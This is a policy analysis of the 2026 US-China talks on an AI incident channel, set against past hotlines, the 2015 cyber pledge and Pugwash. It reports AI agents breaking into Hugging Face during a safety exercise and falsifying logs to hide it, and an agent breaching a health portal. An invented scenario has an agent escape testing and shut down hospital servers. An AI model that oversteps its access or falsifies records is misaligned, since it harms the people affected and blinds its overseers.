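The two texts omit most of what officials would need to prepare for a meeting, including which agencies will lead, how often they will meet and what they will discuss beyond risks and benefits. "Benefits" is broad enough that China could use it to bring up its access to American technology, which Washington kept off the agenda in 2024.

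Other parts of the two documents bear on AI. The American one, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records that Trump argued for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese list omits this but adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. An accident with an AI-enabled weapon could fall under that memorandum or the AI incident channel, and the Chinese text does not explain how the two would work together.

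### The dispute over the name

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the White House text would exclude nearly every current AI system from the incident channel. The administration plainly does not intend this, but the double meaning would cause trouble in a legal agreement.

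The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Trump posted after the talks only that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. When reporters asked about the American wording, a spokesperson said that China "respects" the US choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This response avoided contradicting Trump, while China kept "AI" in its own text.

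A more serious disagreement, over the role of the United Nations, came up again two days later. Guo Jiakun, another Chinese spokesman, called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI but said the UN should have the central role in a fairer global system. Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva. The White House passage on the dialogue does not mention the UN.

### From New York to Shenzhen

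On 10 November, a week before leaving for China, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, The Straits Times reported.

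This went well beyond what Bessent had described in May. Stopping terrorists from getting a model does not require the two governments to reveal much about their own models, but comparing tests might. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese readout, they promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for the overall relationship. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

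As of early December, it is unclear whether the AI round due in November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said only that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Bloomberg's report on the talks places Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at Trump's side, but it mentions no separate AI meeting and names no AI delegates. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

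The difference matters because presidents at a summit have little time for technical detail. Before Shenzhen, experts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the round could succeed without a sweeping agreement if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, their safety practices and the risks they saw. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". A promise of more cooperation in a readout does not show that the two sides had this conversation.

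### Human control of military decisions

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed his account beside one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's sentence does not mention the military.

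If Bessent described the conversation accurately, the two presidents went much further than Biden and Xi did in Lima in 2024, when they affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new principle would also cover conventional weapons and cyberattacks. However, the two halves of Bessent's statement set different limits. The first half would seem to forbid a ship's computer from shooting down an incoming missile before any officer could react, because no human would take part in the decision. The second half might allow it, because shooting down one missile is probably not a major military action.

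The evidence for an agreement is also weaker than it was for the Lima statement in 2024, when both governments published the same basic principle in their own summaries. This time Bessent described on television what Xi had accepted, while China reported only a general remark close to what Xi had already said at the White House in September. Bessent may have put a private understanding more bluntly than the Chinese would, or he may have read more into Xi's words than Xi meant. China has not confirmed the wider principle, so it remains an American claim about what was agreed.

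### The new chip restrictions

In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Days before the summit, Washington had stepped up efforts to limit China's access to the technology behind AI. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury and the State Department, whose secretaries sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, both helped draft the new measures, which were China's main complaint. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

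Export controls had taken over much of the Geneva session in 2024, but they did not prevent a friendly summit in Shenzhen. Xi met Trump at the airport and told him that the two sides should manage disagreements constructively. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said the summit was friendly because Chinese officials blame the new restrictions on divisions inside the administration, and so have a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. Trump seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from less advanced ones that American companies could still sell.

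If Garcia Herrero is right, Xi promised to cooperate on AI as part of a general effort to keep Trump friendly, so the promise is weak evidence of how much China wants the dialogue. Relations could also worsen soon. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the trade truce ends on 10 January. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions among the problems that analysts expect to test the improved relationship.

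### What the incident channel still needs

When Bessent spoke on 10 November, the two countries had still only agreed to create the incident channel. After the September summit, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA what would have to happen first.

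He began with domestic rules. A government can warn another about an accident only if it knows about it, and serious AI incidents are likely to happen inside private companies. Both countries would therefore need to require major AI companies to report such incidents. As the Asia Society describes it, Trump's June order does not impose this requirement, because it is voluntary and deals with testing models before release.

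The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do severe physical or economic damage. He gave the example of an AI system mistakenly launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

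During what VOA calls a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models recently broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would cover this, but Chan's might not, unless the financial damage was large. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but could produce so many that officials stop treating them as urgent, while a high one might leave the line unused until people have been hurt.

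Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the country where it started has a reason to use the channel to explain, because the other side might otherwise assume it was under attack. A government that had attacked on purpose would have no such reason, so the victim would probably call instead. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both leaders.

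The channel also needs people who can understand a warning. Triolo suggested assigning technical staff to it, in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal to a rival government what an unreleased model can do or where the sender's defences failed.

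### Who has the expertise and who has the authority

Those people are hard to find. The Asia Society analysis, written between the June order and the September summit, argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know how to test advanced AI are usually not the ones who can make policy. The table gives the main examples.

| Task | United States | China |
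|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department; the Energy Department's national laboratories | State-linked institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Security and regulation | The National Security Agency and White House cyber officials | The internet regulator, the police and the security services |
| Dealing with the other government | The Treasury and the State Department | The Foreign Ministry and the trade negotiators |
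| Reaching the leader | Bessent | Senior party officials, especially Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi |

CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Working with China could also be awkward, because CAISI assesses the abilities of Chinese models and belongs to the department that enforces export controls.

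Unlike the American officials in Geneva, Bessent is close to Trump, but the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI. The Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want a place in the talks.

China's internet regulator has more formal power over AI services than CAISI has over American models, since companies must register generative AI with it and undergo security assessments before launch. But it is mainly responsible for online content, data and algorithms, and the Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct other ministries, the security services or the military. It also relies on outside experts such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Because CnAISDA is only a network, an American agency might have no single Chinese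 organisation to work with.

The Asia Society concludes that an agreement between leaders will create "a channel, not a process" unless there are agencies able to carry it out. It thinks this happened after Geneva, because generalists rather than technical agencies had staffed the American side of the talks.

That explanation gives too little weight to politics. Trump's incoming team showed little interest in the dialogue, according to Sullivan, and a delegation full of engineers would probably not have changed this. In September 2026 Trump still wanted to keep things as they were. The analysis acknowledges that mistrust and competition are fundamental. Its narrower claim, that weak institutions can stop governments from using political goodwill when it exists, is convincing. The delay after May is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. Triolo's comments to VOA also support it,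 but they are not independent evidence, because he is an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's China centre and the analysis draws on his work.

The Asia Society recommends starting with risks that both governments already recognise. It considers biological, chemical and nuclear misuse the most promising topics, because neither country wants third parties to gain the knowledge needed for it. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since 2024, under top-secret conditions, and China's own AI safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive topic, because the US accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing technology. Yet Triolo expects the channel to deal first with incidents such as a runaway hacking agent.

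The unofficial dialogues could supply some of the missing expertise. The Asia Society names Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, who all signed the scientists' statements, among the most likely sources of the technical knowledge and trust that official talks will need. If China included Zeng in its delegation, the Asia Society would take that as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the dialogue. American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with these scientists when the Asia Society was writing.

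### Chinese conditions and the limits of the relationship

Around the time of Trump's visit in May, Chinese specialists described what they wanted from official talks. They were not speaking for the government, but according to AI Safety in China, which collected their views, such writing helps shape the debate there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set three conditions.

Her first condition is reciprocity. Each side should share reports of safety incidents, its methods for evaluating models and its techniques for detecting fake images and video. China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system of risk assessment that the United States had designed alone. Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices seems to meet this condition, but the two sides may disagree about what a fair exchange includes. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system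 without access to it. The Asia Society warns that this can sound to officials in Washington like a request for sensitive American technology.

Cai's second condition is that the talks cover only serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, and ways of reporting incidents. She does not want safety to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. This could conflict with the aim Bessent announced in May. Anyone can download an open-source model, including terrorists, so a serious attempt to keep powerful models away from them would probably have to address open release. The two governments could easily agree on that goal but disagree about what developers may publish.

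Cai's third condition is that other countries, especially developing ones, must have a part in governing AI. A two-country dialogue cannot meet this condition by itself, which may be one reason Chinese officials keep mentioning the United Nations. Other Chinese specialists put more emphasis on the two powers. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world towards an effective framework.

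Xiao Qian shares Cai's preference for a narrow agenda and called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges about testing, exercises based on imagined crises, work on terminology, and communication about AI incidents. In September the governments agreed to communicate about AI incidents, and in November Bessent brought up technical exchanges about testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, including employment, climate change and public health. A longer agenda would give both sides more chances to find agreement, but it would also demand more of the few officials who understand the technology.

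Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the US–China relationship can support anything so ambitious. He said at a panel that VOA covered that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most it can support. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on cooperation harder. McGuire still thinks the talks could help each government understand the dangers and serve as a confidence-building measure.

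Most of what happened in November fits McGuire's view. Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout but announced no new institution or rule. The exception is Bessent's account of the conversation about military decisions, because a promise to keep humans involved in all of them would go far beyond the September agreement. If China confirmed that promise, McGuire would have underestimated what the talks could achieve.

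## US–China hotlines and the 2015 cyber agreement

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would add to several official channels the two countries already have for dangerous moments. Since 1998 they have set up regular talks on accidents at sea and a telephone link between their defence ministries, and have promised not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. Each arrangement had the official authority that the AI experts lack, but the channels often failed when relations were bad. That is also when one country is most likely to mistake the other's AI accident for an attack.

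### Regular talks on accidents at sea

The two countries' defence ministers, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It is meant to help each country's navy and air force understand what the other's are doing when they operate close together, so that a near miss does not become a collision or a fight. The full text, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) in "The World and Japan" Database, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Working groups of specialists study particular problems and report to the annual meeting. Either side can propose a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other has to agree. The delegations sign a summary that they may publish, and keep the details confidential.

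The agreement does not give commanders a way to reach each other in an emergency, and its obligations are weak. A side that can't attend a meeting only has to notify the other in writing, and either can withdraw with three months' notice. These terms probably made the agreement easier to sign, but they make it easy to stop meeting. The meetings were supposed to be annual, but by April 2002, more than four years after the signing, the two sides had held only three, according to the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002).

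A session in December 2020 failed. The Americans accused the Chinese of not attending, while the Chinese complained that the Americans had tried to force the agenda, the South China Morning Post reported a year later in *US and China maritime defence talks to resume*. The 1998 text requires both sides to accept the agenda, so a dispute over topics can prevent a meeting.

The talks restarted online in December 2021, but Beijing suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Officers did not meet under the agreement again until April 2024, in Honolulu (US Department of Defense, 2024). They have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their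 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

A year earlier, in Hawaii, the two navies had reviewed "typical cases" of encounters to help crews behave more professionally. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reported that China's navy also used its statement on the meeting to criticise American patrols near Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Discussing real cases can teach each side what the other considers dangerous, but neither navy's statements show whether the encounters became safer.

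### A telephone link that needs an appointment

The Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries agreed to in 2008, is supposed to work faster. One capital sends the other a request for an encrypted call or video meeting between senior officials, but the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to AP (2023). The officials can talk immediately if both want to.

On 4 February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese military never connected the call. Its spokesman later said that the "irresponsible and erroneous" American action had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks, according to The Washington Times (2023). The request had reached Beijing, so the call failed for political rather than technical reasons.

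The link had problems from the start. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told AP that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings, but that on sensitive matters they would promise to check with their leaders and then nothing would happen.

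An older hotline between the two capitals did no better. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy plane in 2001.

American specialists explain this silence in different ways. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, pointed to a basic difference in how the two countries view hotlines. China's political leaders consult one another slowly and do not let generals negotiate with a rival on their own. They also suspect the United States of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington.

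A slow chain of command could explain the day's delay in 2009, but not the 2023 refusal, for which China gave a political reason. Suspicion of American motives fits that refusal and the embassy bombing better, because in both cases the United States had just used force against something Chinese and then wanted to talk. After an AI accident, the injured country might likewise be unwilling to listen to the one that caused it.

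The two militaries have been trying to improve these arrangements for years. Their Crisis Communications Working Group agreed in October 2020 that they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*. In November 2026, officials met in Washington to discuss "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* reported. The military memorandum that China announced after the September summit was still unfinished in November. Progress had been slow partly because American officials disagreed with each other, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

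### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so a government could still steal the plans of a fighter jet for its own air force.

The best-known measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company studied 72 hacking groups that it suspected were based in China or supported its interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 on American networks. Active break-ins fell from 60–70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015, by Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart. These monthly figures add up to more than 262, probably because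 a break-in counts in every month it remains active. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

The pledge can't have caused most of this, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking. Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and shortly before Xi's visit that September, news reports suggested that Obama was about to use them against China. Meanwhile, Xi was bringing the military's hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye attributes the decline to these pressures and to earlier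 public exposure of Chinese hackers. According to MIT Technology Review, John Carlin stressed the indictments when he spoke about the decline, but he had an interest in that explanation because he had led the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage.

Diplomacy may still have helped. Hacking fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment during the meeting. If so, the coming summit influenced China before the agreement was reached.

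FireEye's analysts relied on their own investigations and the networks they monitored, so some of the decline could reflect hackers becoming harder to detect. At least 13 Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye described the remaining threat as "more focused, calculated, and still successful".

Even a detected break-in might not prove that China had broken the pledge. In 2014 one Chinese group packaged files about navigation projects on an American software company's network, probably to steal them. The group returned in early 2016 and viewed files from the same project. Navigation technology can be used in missiles or commercial products. To show a violation, the United States would have had to establish what the hackers wanted the files for and whether the Chinese government had knowingly supported them. FireEye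 acknowledged that it could not classify such cases with certainty without knowing how the data would be used.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026 that the agreement was "short-lived and unenforceable". He added that neither country trusts the other to judge "intent". He is probably right about enforcement, since the text assigned nobody to decide what a hacker had intended. FireEye's figures suggest that commercial hacking was rare for at least several months after the pledge, but they stop in mid-2016, so they don't show how long that lasted. According to China-US Focus, US officials have since accused Chinese hackers of planting malicious software in American power, water and transport systems. That could do more harm than stealing trade secrets, but the 2015 pledge does not cover it.

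### Why governments close channels they need

After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, none of which had caused the dispute. Suspending talks is an easy way to protest because it kills no one, costs little money, and can be reversed at any time. It is most effective when the other side values the talks. The Americans had pushed for military hotlines for decades, so refusing to use one was an obvious way for China to show anger.

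According to Elmgren and Koh, China made the telephone link effectively unusable without formally suspending it, by leaving it dormant during Pelosi's visit and cancelling several related military talks. The United States also cancels meetings during disputes. After the balloon crossed the country, Washington called off a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that was meant to improve relations.

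A better telephone would not prevent any of this or have helped the Chinese staff Sedney described, who could answer a call but had no authority to discuss it. Clearer language might have made the cyber pledge easier to apply, but the two governments would still have needed a way to establish the facts. "Intent" was a poor test because the accused government usually held the best evidence of it.

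The maritime talks did at least resume after their suspensions. When the two militaries were ready to meet in 2024, they already had a signed agreement and an established format, whereas the Geneva talks on AI produced neither.

### A maritime model for AI incidents

A 2024 article in China-US Focus doubted that a hotline for AI incidents would be of much use, given the record of earlier crisis lines. Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published in September 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They propose a standing dialogue and argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and gives both sides something they value.

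The proposed dialogue would have four functions. Officials would first agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents. They would routinely exchange information about risks, past incidents and their domestic rules. They would also set up procedures for notifying each other when something goes wrong. After an incident, they would consult each other and review what had happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, and the two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. The subgroups would cover both military and civilian AI and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. For physical accidents involving military AI, such as a collision with an autonomous ship, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the telephone link.

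The proposal takes its basic format from the 1998 maritime agreement, in which specialists do the detailed work and report to a senior meeting. It adds a notification procedure, which that agreement lacks. It also gives companies a role, because private developers run most advanced AI systems and may be the only people who know why one failed, whereas the navies own the ships and planes they discuss.

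Elmgren had already set out some of the institute's ideas with Koh after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. They proposed a voluntary channel limited to technical facts. It would be run by civilian agencies, because they thought military ones were more vulnerable to political disputes. One option was for the State Department to run the American end with help from the testing specialists at CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry would run the other end with its internet regulator, whose staff could send a warning to technical experts without waiting for it to go up the political hierarchy.

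Giving a technical agency that freedom would address the problem Sedney described, if China's leaders allowed it. Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular exchanges in quiet periods to keep the channel ready. Sedney's experience suggests that practice alone won't be enough, because the same Chinese staff who took holiday greetings had nothing to say in a crisis. Staff would also need permission to reply to a real warning.

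### An invented incident at a hospital network

The following incident is invented. In March 2027 an American company asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a test copy of a hospital computer system. A configuration mistake lets the agent reach the internet, where it finds a real network that runs the same software and serves eleven hospitals in Chengdu, China. The agent breaks in and tests a flaw, which shuts down the servers that hold patient records. The hospitals postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

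A milder incident may already have happened. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Hospital staff notice the failure within minutes. By the fourth hour, Chinese engineers have traced the intrusion to rented servers in the United States, but they cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. In the sixth hour, an employee of the American company reads the agent's logs, realises what it has done and switches it off. None of the earlier channels would have helped with detection. A collision at sea is obvious to both crews, so the maritime agreement needed no way to detect one.

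The Chinese authorities would probably learn of an AI incident quickly. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The US government depends on the company to tell it. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy institute GCSP, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some that involve loss of control, and New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours. But these are state laws, and a report under them need not reach the federal officials responsible for warning China.

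If the company took all 72 hours to report and told only a state agency, Washington might still know nothing on the fourth day, and the telephone link would have failed because nobody had used it.

*Notification.* Suppose instead that the company calls CAISI immediately, and the State Department sends Beijing a written warning in the tenth hour. The warning contains the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used, the flaw it exploited and when the company switched it off. The incident meets Elmgren and Koh's definition because an AI system's unexpected behaviour has endangered lives and calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

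The 2015 cyber pledge would not have helped here, because it covers theft for commercial advantage and the agent stole nothing. Even if China kept to the 48-hour limit for replying, it might not answer a request made over the telephone link in the tenth hour until the fifty-eighth. The maritime agreement would allow a special meeting only if China agreed to one.

Someone in Beijing now has to acknowledge the warning, pass the details to the engineers in Chengdu and send back their questions. Suppose also that a senior American politician visited Taiwan the week before. If the warning had gone through the telephone link, China might have refused to talk, as it did in 2023, or its staff might have promised to check with their leaders. China might already have suspended the maritime talks.

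A new AI channel could fail the same way. Elmgren and Koh's version is voluntary, so China would have no duty to reply. Chinese officials might also suspect that the United States had deliberately attacked the hospitals and was pretending it was an accident, since a real attacker could send the same message.

Unlike a request for a call, a written warning can help even if nobody replies. The engineers in Chengdu can compare the addresses and times with their own records and close the flaw. If the details match, the American explanation becomes easier to believe, though someone may still have ordered the attack. But the warning will reach the engineers only if an official in Beijing reads it and is allowed to pass it on, even when relations are poor.

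*Review.* Once the hospitals are working again, specialists from both countries need to find out how the agent escaped and whether the warning could have come sooner. The maritime talks are a good model because officers already use them to go over past encounters. But if China suspended the review for about twenty months, as it did the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit, the review would come too late, because the company would probably have replaced the AI model by then. Under the cyber pledge, the two governments would be left arguing about intent, with nobody they both trusted to settle the matter.

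The agent's logs would be the best evidence that no person had ordered the attack, but the company or the US government might refuse to show them to Chinese investigators for fear of revealing what the system can do.

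## Soviet–American scientists' talks and the Kissinger–Dobrynin backchannel

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with evidence when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Each wanted proof that the other was not testing in secret, but Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would spy. Scientists from both countries worked on the problem outside government, and supporters of unofficial AI talks often cite their work as a precedent. Guest and colleagues drew on the Pugwash Conferences more than on any other past event in their advice for organisers of AI safety dialogues.

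### Pugwash and the "black boxes"

The first Pugwash Conference met in July 1957 at the Nova Scotia home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. A year later the American, British and Soviet governments sponsored a conference of experts in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The governments had therefore been working on detection for four years when Pugwash scientists discussed automatic seismic stations in September 1962.

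Underground tests were the hardest to police because seismometers thousands of kilometres away could detect an explosion of a few kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT), but it might look like an earthquake. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, reported figures from congressional testimony. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. Distant instruments could definitely identify 20 as earthquakes and detect some signs that another 75 were, which left 75 unidentified. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the most suspicious sites.

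At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, Soviet and American scientists discussed placing unmanned stations, nicknamed "black boxes", in earthquake zones in both countries. Each station would be an underground vault whose recording equipment stayed sealed between visits by international staff. Recordings made near an earthquake would make it easier to recognise, so fewer events would need an inspection. Witnesses in Congress estimated that the stations would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent.

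The idea reached the top of both governments within about three months. On 19 December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy suggesting three locations for such stations in the Soviet Union. He described the black boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that he had heard they were a Soviet proposal. The Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken as individuals, had not consulted responsible officials, and included no seismologists. Kennedy took their signatures to mean only that the idea deserved further study.

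George Shultz later feared that Track 2 talks could send this kind of false signal. But official diplomacy had also produced a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed Ambassador Arthur Dean had indicated that Washington might accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy could try to clear up both problems in one letter because he and Khrushchev already wrote to each other directly.

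The two sides soon began bargaining over the number and location of the stations. Khrushchev's three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so Kennedy doubted that stations there would help explain many suspicious events. He asked for several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of his. American and Soviet diplomats then met ten times in January 1963 and exchanged lists of stations and measurements of background noise, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January and took the matter back to an eighteen-country disarmament committee.

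The United States reportedly wanted at least seven to ten stations. Khrushchev hoped they could largely replace inspectors, while Kennedy's government saw them as a supplement. By March the United States had reduced its demand for inspections from twelve to twenty a year to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above two or three. He wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he was accepting a few only to get an agreement. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, American negotiators replied that the verification system was "an integrated structure" in which one weak part would affect the rest.

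The treaty the three nuclear powers signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, blame the omission on the Soviet refusal to accept the inspections that Washington demanded. The black boxes had no role in the treaty because they were meant to help identify underground explosions. Official talks on detection were already under way when Pugwash gave Khrushchev the black boxes to offer, but they couldn't settle how many foreigners he would let into the country.

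### What participants took home

The idea that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over came up at the London conference, though the physicist Freeman Dyson had a low opinion of that meeting. In *Pugwash 1962*, an article written soon afterwards, he argued that hundreds of people in a lecture hall could not get to know one another, and he much preferred a smaller meeting in Cambridge the week before.

At Cambridge, Dyson's working group spent three days talking freely about how to keep the peace in a disarmed world. It lost the fourth day to haggling over a written statement, because the Soviet members wanted one to take home and promised to circulate it at a high level. The statement covered only points nobody seriously objected to, a weakness it shared with the AI scientists' statements.

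The scientists also shared ideas without agreeing on a text. The American strategist Donald Brennan described to several Soviet participants a combination lock for nuclear weapons. The local commander would not know the combination, so he could not use the weapon until a higher headquarters unlocked it. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, recalls that most of his listeners showed little interest, but the physicist Lev Artsimovitch pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target and put Brennan's sketch in his pocket. Brennan was sure Artsimovitch would carry the idea home but had no evidence of what happened to it there. Such a lock makes a country's weapons safer even if its rival has none, so Brennan could offer the idea without asking for anything in return.

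Pugwash also had trouble getting a hearing in Washington. Guest and colleagues cite historians who found that Eaton's money damaged its credibility there because Americans considered him biased towards communism. President Lyndon Johnson's administration later kept its distance from the group because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

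The idea of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union came up again in 1985. That August the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests, but President Ronald Reagan refused to do the same, citing doubts about verification. The two governments were not negotiating a complete test ban, because President Jimmy Carter had broken off those talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan had not resumed them. But they still had a working official relationship, with embassies and negotiations on other nuclear weapons issues.

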